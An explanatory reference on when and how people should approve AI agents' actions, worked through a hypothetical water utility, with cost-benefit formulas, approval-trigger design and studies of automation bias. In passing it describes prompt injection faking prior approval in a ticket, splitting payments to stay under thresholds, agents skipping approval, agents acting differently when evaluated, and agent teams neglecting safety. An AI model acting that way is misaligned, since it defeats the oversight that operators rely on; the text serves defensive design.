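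CISA and its co-authors also tell operators to set performance and safety thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, but again suggest no values. They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. This advice supports the utility's decision to have its chief engineer, rather than the agent, set the safe range of pump speeds.

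### A simple rule for when review pays

A manager who has read all this guidance still has to decide which actions are worth a person's time. The following rule is this reference's own and doesn't come from any of the frameworks. It needs four estimates:

- *p* is the chance that the agent's action is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that a reviewer catches the error.
- *L* is the loss if the wrong action goes ahead.
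- *c* is the cost of one review.

Without review, the average loss per action is p × L. With review, only the errors that the reviewer misses cause a loss, so the average falls to p × (1 − d) × L. The difference is p × d × L. Review therefore pays when:

**p × d × L > c**

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, a reviewer catches 80% of its errors, and each review costs $3 (five minutes at $36 an hour).

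| Loss from one error | Saved by each review | Gain after the $3 cost | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.20 | −$2.80 | $0.05 |
| $2,000 | $8 | $5 | $2 |
| $500,000 | $2,000 | $1,997 | $500 |

With these estimates, review saves more than it costs when an error would cause a loss of more than $750. If the utility assigned the three losses to its ticket work, office changes and pump proposals, reviewing all 700 ticket actions would cost $2,100 a day and prevent only $140 in losses. Reviewing the 250 office changes would cost $750 a day and prevent $2,000 in losses.

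Reviewing the 50 pump proposals would cost $150 and reduce the expected loss by $100,000, but an expected loss of $500 per proposal, or $25,000 a day, would remain. An action is worth allowing only if its benefit exceeds the remaining expected loss plus the cost of review, which here total $503 per proposal. If a better pump setting saves $40 of electricity, the utility should forbid the agent to propose it.

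Tighter limits could also make the worst outcome less serious. Suppose the chief engineer narrows the range of permitted speeds until the loss from an error falls to $10,000. The remaining expected loss is then $10 per proposal. Adding the $3 review brings the total to $13, well below the $40 benefit. Such limits can therefore make an action acceptable when better review alone would not.

The calculation should cover one type of action at a time. Resetting an ordinary password and updating the payroll server are both changes to office computers, but averaging the two would lead to too much review of the password reset and too little of the server update.

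### Where the rule breaks down

The utility won't know the chance of error precisely, especially for a new agent, but it often doesn't need to. With the same reviewer and cost, reviewing a $50 action is worth the cost only if the agent is wrong more than 7.5% of the time. Reviewing a $500,000 action is worth it even if the agent is wrong once in 100,000 times. Testing is most useful for losses in between, where the estimate matters most. The 80% catch rate is also an assumption, and a tired or hurried reviewer may catch far fewer errors.

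Errors can be correlated, meaning one cause produces many of them. A faulty software update could disable all the utility's office computers on the same morning, which would do much more damage than the same number of failures spread over a year. The rule doesn't account for this because it treats each action separately. A limit on how many computers the agent may change at once would help more than 250 individual reviews. Agreement between several agents is also weak protection if they all run on the same model, because they may make the same mistake.

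An error rate measured on ordinary work is almost useless for predicting how a system will fare under attack, because an attacker who can inject instructions will choose the most harmful action available, disguise it to get past the reviewer and try again if it fails. For any component that reads outsiders' text, narrow permissions are better protection than a low error rate. Attackers can also stay just below a threshold. If payments over $1,000 need approval, ten payments of $999 may get through, so the utility also needs a limit on the daily total.

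Some harms can't be measured well in dollars. If unsafe water makes a customer ill, the cost to the utility is a poor measure of what the customer has lost. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $50,000, even though the larger loss might bankrupt a small organisation. For threats to life, legal rights or the organisation's survival, managers should set fixed limits first and use the rule only for choices within them.

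### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

A threshold set before launch relies on guesses that experience can correct. Besides phased access, the joint agentic guidance recommends graduated autonomy, in which an agent gains independence in steps guided by continuous evaluation. The agencies also suggest trust scores that fall when an agent behaves unusually, and rules that automatically restrict its permissions. They don't say how many successful actions an agent needs before it gains more independence.

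IMDA suggests starting with experienced users, more secure tools or lower-risk internal systems. It treats a change in autonomy, like a new model, as a material change that may need a full governance review. Small refinements to a prompt can go through a lighter process. Switching off an approval requirement deserves more attention than most software changes, even though it may take only one click.

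The utility could write its test for promotion in advance. Suppose it wants to stop reviewing updates on ordinary office computers once it is 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.5%. Reviewers would have to check about 600 updates in a row without finding an error if they catch every error, or about 750 if they catch 80%. At 250 changes a day, either number would take only a few days, which is too short to include unusual updates or a busy period. The utility should therefore also require a minimum period, perhaps two months. For pump proposals, the period should cover a full year because demand for water changes with the seasons.

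This calculation assumes that the updates are independent and typical of future work. It does not account for attackers, and the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. After a promotion, the utility should continue to check a random sample, much as Dayos audits its Tier 1 tickets.

Organizations should withdraw autonomy faster than they grant it. A serious error, an attempt to exceed permissions or a sudden rise in rejected proposals could restore review immediately, without a committee decision. The count should also restart when the vendor replaces the model, because the earlier record applies only to the old version. IMDA also lists changes in business conditions and regulation as reasons for a new review.

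### Thresholds that developers set for their own models

The companies that build the most advanced models use another kind of threshold, called a capability threshold, which describes something a model could do, whoever uses it, that would call for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes several, such as one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers AI that dramatically speeds up research in sensitive fields, with an initial focus on AI research.

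A model or group of models can meet the research threshold in Anthropic's policy in two ways. The models could be capable of replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Alternatively, the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one, so models that normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure would have to improve 81-fold.

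On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the filing concerned where the company's research is heading.

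Even a numerical threshold left room for disagreement. The independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's models from July, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in Anthropic's private report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

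Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and regular assessments of its models' behaviour. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to those on its own. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

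A deployer's thresholds deal with a much narrower problem than a developer's. Anthropic has to consider what its models could do across the world, while the utility has to consider what one agent can do with the utility's computers and pumps. Even a model far below every capability threshold could propose a pump speed that bursts a main, so a vendor's statement that its model is below a developer's threshold is no reason to give an agent more autonomy. A model above a threshold might still be safe for sorting tickets if it can only read them.

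Deployers can still follow Anthropic in building expected changes into the threshold. Error counts and incident reports describe what has already happened. If the utility knows that its vendor will install a more capable model in March, or that the agent will soon get access to another network, it should reassess the risk before the change. It should also record its evidence and reasoning in enough detail for an outsider to challenge them.

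## Deciding when a person must approve

Managers can use risk tiers to decide which kinds of action deserve a person's attention. Software needs a more exact condition, called a trigger, to determine at each request whether the action must wait for approval.

### Common triggers

IMDA names four kinds of trigger, and ASD's ACSC and its partners add requests to delete logs. The utility's entries are illustrative.

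| Trigger | Examples in the guidance | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law, anything that may create liability | Any pump proposal, any update to the payroll server |
| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data, sending messages, making payments | Wiping a returned laptop |
| Unusual | Entering a system outside the agent's work, choosing a delivery route twice the median length | Updating 40 computers in a job that normally covers three |
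| Chosen by the user | Purchases above an amount the user sets | A department head asks to approve password resets for her own staff |
| Deleting logs | Any request to delete logs or audit records | Always, although the agent has no write access to logs anyway |

Some of these examples are too broad to copy. The joint guidance also lists "network egress", which means data leaving the organisation's network. Requiring approval for this and for IMDA's "sending communications" would hold up every reply the ticket component sends to a customer. IMDA offers its list only as possibilities, so the utility could require approval just for replies that promise money or discuss whether the water is safe to drink. It should record that exception and who accepted it.

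Requiring approval for unusual actions depends on knowing what is normal, which is easy for delivery routes but hard for an agent in its first week. Software outside the agent should compare its actions with the norm, since an agent following an injected instruction can't be relied on to flag its own behaviour as odd. Users' own limits should only add to the organisation's, so a department head can ask for more approvals than company policy requires but can't waive any.

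### Why the agent should not decide

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is needed. They give no reason alongside the recommendation, but several of the risks they describe elsewhere support it. An agent may take a shortcut to its goal, such as skipping a 20-minute wait for approval. Developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, not to recognise the limits of their knowledge, so a model can treat a dangerous step as routine. An attacker can also mislead the agent by writing "the manager has already approved this" in a ticket.

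OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, now at version 1.0, lists 191 testable requirements. A draft of its chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires ordinary program logic or a policy engine to enforce every access decision, so a claim in the model's output that a user has permission has no effect. The draft also requires the software to block privileged or irreversible actions until it has received and verified a person's approval. OWASP puts this approval requirement at the lowest of its three levels, which means every AI system should meet it.

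The joint guidance also recommends configuring agents to stop and escalate in uncertain situations, which leaves some decisions to the agent. The two recommendations are compatible if the agent can only add to the required approvals. The utility's office component may request approval for an update that no rule covers, but it can't skip the approval for the payroll server, however confident the model's output sounds.

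### Designing the request

IMDA advises that approval requests be short and clear, show the risk, and leave out long logs and raw data. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, does this by adding a plain explanation to complicated commands. For a database backup, CodeBuddy explains what it will copy, where it will save the file, that the developer will have to enter a password, and that the original database will not change. IMDA doesn't report whether these explanations helped developers catch mistakes.

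A short description can also leave out the dangerous part of an action. OWASP's draft chapter calls for the complete details, such as the exact command, recipient and amount, with nothing cut or reworded. An approval request can still be easy to read if it starts with a summary and shows the exact action below. The exact action matters most when the model writes the summary, because a prompt injection that changes what the agent does can also change how the agent describes it. IMDA warns that even without an attacker, a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain its actions.

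A request at the utility might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Part | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Raise pump 4 from 55% to 70% of maximum speed |
| Context | High demand forecast in the northern district from 06.00; sensor readings from 05.40 |
| Side effects | Higher pressure in the northern main, more electricity used |
| Risk | High: too much pressure could burst the main |
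| Choices | Approve, reject, or edit the speed within the permitted 40% to 80% |
| Expires | 05.55 |

The model supplies only the pump number and the speed. Ordinary software fills in the rest from the sensors, the demand forecast and the chief engineer's rules.

IMDA bases the form of the person's response on what is being decided. Approving or rejecting is enough for a simple request, such as access to a database. For an agent's plan, it may be more productive to let the person edit the plan before the agent starts. The software should then check the edited plan against the same limits as the original, because the person may have made a typing error.

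For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that organisations can require a written justification before the person approves or rejects. This makes sense for approvals, since the reviewer must find a reason to approve. It is more doubtful for rejections, because tired operators will approve if refusing takes more writing, and even equal paperwork discourages a quick refusal in an emergency. The utility could require a reason for approving a high-risk action and make it optional for rejecting one.

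Reviewers also need to know where the agent tends to go wrong. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, requires human approval at shortlisting and final selection, and shows recruiters a matching score with the reasons for each ranking. It trains them to expect that the agent may misjudge unusual careers and that its scores are less reliable for candidates with little recorded history. Recruiters can override any recommendation, but they will miss a good candidate whom the agent ranked 80th if they only look at the top ten.

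### Tying an approval to one action

An approval is worth little if the action can change afterwards. Suppose the IT duty manager approves an update for 20 computers, and the agent then sends the same command to 200. Under OWASP's draft chapter, the system would prevent this as follows:

1. The software records the exact action, who requested it and in what context, and adds a random value that it will never use again.
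2. When the manager approves, the software signs the whole record cryptographically.
3. Before anything runs, the software compares the action with the signed record. It refuses if any detail differs, if someone has already used the approval, or if the approval has expired.

This is much stricter than CodeBuddy's default for running commands, where one approval can last indefinitely. The draft puts these requirements at OWASP's second level, for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions. OWASP recommends the third and strictest level for critical infrastructure, so the utility should meet both. A buyer who wants them in a contract should quote version 1.0, because OWASP changed the wording and numbering after the draft.

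### Time limits and unanswered requests

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of engineering advice from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends setting a time window for each review and an escalation path for when the main reviewer is unavailable, but it doesn't suggest how long the window should be. A sensible limit depends on how quickly the facts behind the request change. A pump proposal based on readings from 05.40 may be wrong by 06.30, so 15 minutes is reasonable, while an ordinary software update can wait until the next working day. Approvals can go out of date too. If the operator approves the pump change at 05.50 but a fault delays it until 08.00, someone should review it again.

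If nobody answers an approval request, the software should refuse the action. IMDA recommends denying by default when supervisors are unreachable and when an agent attempts a new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval policy. Letting an action go ahead after ten minutes of silence turns a human in the loop into a human on the loop at a time when nobody is watching.

Refusing a proposal can also cause harm if doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose demand rises sharply at 06.00 and nobody answers a proposal to pump more. A denial must leave the conventional controls running the pump, not stop the pump. If the operator hasn't answered within, say, five minutes, the request should go to the utility's shift supervisor. If the utility can't run safely without the agent's proposals, it has a staffing problem or a weak fallback, and automatic approval would only hide that.

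A refusal also shouldn't stop the agent's other work. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working in part when some functions fail. The ticket component could keep answering customers while pump proposals wait. Repeated requests after a refusal should raise an alert, because the agent may be stuck or under attack.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act doesn't list actions that need approval. Article 14 instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to make effective human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, sets out what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

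- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

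The provider can build these measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. They must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Understanding the limitations of a pump agent that counts as high-risk would include knowing whether the vendor tested it during a drought. Correctly interpreting its output would include knowing whether "70%" refers to speed or power. The deployer can't work out either from the output alone, so it should ask the vendor before buying the agent.

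Article 14 generally allows a human on the loop, but the power to "reverse" an output is no use once an irreversible action has happened. Although the Act doesn't say so, a provider whose agent takes such actions would find it hard to show effective oversight unless a person had to approve them first.

One rule does require people to confirm a system's output before anyone acts on it. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium lawfully uses such a system and it matches a visitor to a banned fan, staff can't turn him away on that basis until two qualified people have confirmed the match. Under Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm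 Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two may come from one or more organisations and may include the person operating the system.

It is important that the two checkers work separately. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and usually accepts it, the figure stays close to 10%.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is significant because a false match in those fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

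### Approval by several agents

Human review is slow and expensive, so agents could check each other. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend this for moderate-stakes actions, and they recommend also requiring a person's approval for high-stakes ones. They don't specify how many agents should take part, whether the agents should run on different models or whether they must be unanimous.

If three agents must all approve an action, each misses 10% of harmful actions, and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of harmful actions will get through. But if the agents share a model and its mistakes, the figure could be close to 10%. Requiring unanimity also blocks more good actions. If each agent wrongly refuses 5% of them, three independent agents will together block about 14%. The agencies themselves warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

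In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together. They compared a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all using the same model. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

In one task, the agents built a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose figures that made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Programs built by teams of agents caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36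 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

In another task, a news recommender had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest shortfall, 3 points, while the other four models fell 12 to 17 points short. So a team's good result on one task doesn't predict its result on another.

The researchers then tried to close the gap with mutual review, in which no coder could finish a piece of work until a reviewer approved it. They tested three kinds of reviewer (dedicated agents, other coders and the manager), first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. None of the six versions closed the gap reliably.

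Clear responsibility worked better. In the most successful arrangement, one coder became the safety lead, with authority over the whole system, and the manager wrote a safety document for everyone. The table gives estimates for the sepsis task across all five models.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught over the plain team | Share of the gain that testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it account for |
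|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The last column supports the researchers' explanation, diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own modules. They tested the finished program less often and were more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The evidence is weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, a result that was not statistically significant. The researchers observed the behaviours but didn't control them, so the percentages don't prove that the behaviours caused the difference in performance.

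Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test the agencies' proposal directly. Their agents built software over many steps, while an approving agent would judge one finished request and see the whole action. Responsibility may be harder to lose in that setting. The study also covered only one family of models, and no agent was malicious. The study is still good evidence that adding reviewers doesn't by itself make a group of agents safer, even if their instructions mention safety.

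An organisation that adopts the proposal should therefore give one agent the explicit job of blocking unsafe actions, with written criteria, and preferably run it on a different model. It shouldn't copy the study's safety lead exactly, because that agent could change any file in the project, which conflicts with least privilege. A checking agent needs only the power to refuse, though the study doesn't show whether a safety lead limited to that power would work as well.

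For high-stakes actions, the person should decide before seeing the agents' verdicts. An operator who sees three green ticks above the "approve" button is more likely to go along with them. The agencies are right to add a human, but human approval is worth much less if the operator simply trusts the agents' vote.

### How much review the utility can afford

If each review takes three minutes, for example, checking all 250 of the utility's daily computer changes and all 50 pump proposals would take 15 hours, about two people's full-time work. Checking all 50 pump proposals but only a tenth of the computer changes would mean 75 reviews and take 3.75 hours, with 2.5 hours falling to the control-room operators and 1.25 to the IT duty manager.

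These totals would rise to 25 hours and 6.25 hours if each review took five minutes. They also don't show peaks in workload. If 20 pump proposals arrive between 05.00 and 06.00, reviewing them will take an operator the whole hour, and some will expire unanswered.

Having a person review only a random tenth of an agent's 250 daily computer changes saves time because the other 225 go ahead without approval. If the agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, it makes about 1.25 faulty changes a day. A reviewer who sees every change and catches 80% of the faults would stop about one a day. With a random tenth, the same reviewer would stop about one every ten days. The sample is still useful for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, but reviewing it prevents few faults.

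How much this matters depends on the kind of fault. If the agent installs the same faulty update on 40 computers, one after another, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one installation is sampled for review, although on average about nine will go ahead first. If the agent makes a single disastrous change, there is a 90% chance that nobody reviews it beforehand, and an attacker who needs only one harmful change would accept those odds.

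Sampling can also cost more than it saves. With the earlier illustrative loss of $2,000 per faulty change, each review prevents $8 in expected losses. Leaving 225 changes a day unreviewed therefore adds $1,800 in expected losses but saves only $405 in staff time, at three minutes per review and $36 an hour. Sampling saves money overall only when a fault would cost less than about $450.

The utility should therefore sort its computer changes before sampling them. Suppose 30 of the 250 affect important machines such as the payroll server, while automatic rollback keeps the cost of a fault in any of the other 220 below $450. A person would then review all 30, a tenth of the other 220 and all 50 pump proposals. These 102 reviews would take 5.1 hours a day.

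## Checking that human review works

The calculations for the water utility assume that a reviewer catches 80% of the agent's errors, but recent experiments suggest that many reviewers catch far fewer. An organisation that relies on human approval should measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch.

### What reviewers catch in experiments

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six small tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), even though the researchers had warned them that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their certainty at 4 or 5 out of 5.

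A visible failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Eleven cases are too few to trust the exact figure.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of this overreach. Some of it was fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. But 12 let the agent read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet. The study used no real accounts, so people might be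 more careful with their own.

The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's test of its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through each session, saw a permission prompt showing a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Approving it did nothing, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they see so many. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful, and Anthropic published the result to support an automated alternative to human approval.

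Doctors make similar mistakes with AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Nobody had to use the suggestions, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

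*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect support made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Specialists with an accurate tool seem to do much better. In the randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, but the researchers counted only 12 readings in which a pathologist did worse by adopting its error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), however, wrong advice was more of a problem. Medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38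 of 560 assessments, about 7%, while good advice led them to correct a wrong one in only 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The setting may explain much of this variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their real work. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, or gave experts unfamiliar tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The utility therefore can't assume that reviewers in its control room will catch errors at the rate measured in any of these experiments.

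### How people supervise agents in practice

As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

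Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) partly supports this approach, arguing that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to assess the work as it happens. But not every interruption catches an error. In 32% of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone watching also can't step in quickly enough to stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds.

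Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. That share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic had limited knowledge of the systems around each agent. The figures also don't show whether the people involved noticed problems.

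### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

With a 97% approval rate, review can have prevented harm from at most 3% of requests. If more than 3% were harmful, some got through. The 97% of prompts that users approved interrupted them without changing what the agent did. Only a test with known errors, such as the one with 1,053 testers, can show whether people read the requests.

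The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people review a whole plan more carefully than a single command, although they may reject plans because of taste rather than danger.

Approval records can also omit much of what an agent does. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without asking the user, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. An auditor who looks only at approvals would miss these actions, and so should first find out what share of actions reached a reviewer.

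### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and finds that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people can't do well. Yet the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can justify adopting an algorithm it should have rejected by saying that "a human makes the final decision". When that human misses an error, the agency and the vendor can avoid blame, which leaves the reviewer in the moral crumple zone.

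In comments on Google's spam protection, summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green also notes that the overseers have many cases and little time.

The utility's pump proposals show how false assurance can change a decision. With the narrower range of speeds, and assuming operators catch 80% of errors, the remaining expected loss plus the cost of review is $13 per proposal, against a benefit of $40, so the proposals are worth allowing. If operators catch only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the total is about $46, and the utility should forbid the proposals. Review is still worth doing because it prevents $6.80 in losses for every $3 it costs, but managers who assumed the 80% rate would have approved the agent because of a safeguard that misses most errors.

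Green proposes institutional oversight, under which an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. A private company has no equivalent of the public review, but it could easily require the same evidence. Among the main frameworks, the UK code comes closest to requiring such evidence. It has a rule on verifying the technical measures behind human oversight, but it doesn't require anyone to measure what the reviewers catch.

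Green wrote about government algorithms, many of which advise on decisions about people, and the lung pathology trial suggests that human review can work well in some settings. This is compatible with his argument, which depends only on organisations relying on review without checking that it works. Most of the frameworks allow them to do so.

### Do training, expertise and audits help?

The frameworks try to solve this problem by improving the reviewers. IMDA recommends training them to recognise common failures, making sure they have expertise in the subject, and auditing their work regularly. As an example of reviewers who lack expertise, it describes people who use an agent to write software but don't know enough about software engineering to judge the code.

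Expertise has the strongest evidence of improving human review. Among Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but an older experiment with radiologists also found that experience helped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

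Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with AI agents and resolving defects. The utility should therefore choose reviewers who understand pumps rather than enthusiastic AI users.

The evidence for general training is weaker. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered critical evaluation of its output, and the errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

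A warning about the particular case may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed cases using suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which contained errors. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. A green light on a wrong answer might have the opposite effect. Explanations are not a safe substitute, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

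The evidence for auditing reviewers is only indirect. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Feedback may have helped, but practice may have too, and the study had no group without feedback for comparison.

Auditors shouldn't rely only on reviewers' own accounts of how well they are doing. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, but they didn't reliably distinguish good influence from bad.

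### Override rate and response time

IMDA suggests two indicators for these audits. The override rate is how often reviewers reject or modify the agent's actions, and a low rate may mean that they are approving everything. Response time is how long they take over each action, and a short time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. Both are easy to collect, but the override rate is also easy to misread. It depends on three things:

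- *e* is the agent's error rate, the share of its actions that are wrong.
- *d* is the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that reviewers reject.
- *f* is the false-rejection rate, the share of correct actions that reviewers reject.

Out of all actions, reviewers correctly reject a share of e × d and wrongly reject a share of f × (1 − e). Therefore:

**override rate = e × d + f × (1 − e)**

Very different combinations can produce the same result. The table shows two illustrative cases for 1,000 pump proposals, which is 20 days' work at the utility.

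| | Better agent, careful reviewers | Worse agent, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*e*) | 1% | 5% |
| Catch rate (*d*) | 90% | 20% |
| False-rejection rate (*f*) | 0.1% | 0% |
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 9 | 10 |
| Correct proposals rejected | About 1 | 0 |
| **Override rate** | **About 1%** | **1%** |
| Wrong proposals approved | 1 | 40 |

A manager who saw only the 1% override rate couldn't tell these cases apart, although the careless reviewers let through 40 times as many errors. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because the vendor may have improved the agent or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

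A high override rate doesn't prove that review is careful either. The people in Yan's study who reviewed every action refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. If the utility's operators wrongly refused 6% of good proposals and the agent was wrong 0.5% of the time, the override rate would be about 6% even if they caught no errors. A minimum override rate would therefore be a mistake, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting good proposals.

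The indicator is more useful if a second expert rechecks some of the decisions. In a random sample of 100 approved proposals, the expert would find about four errors if the reviewers were the careless ones in the table, and probably none if they were the careful ones. The expert should also check all the rejections, since there are few, to estimate how many were mistaken.

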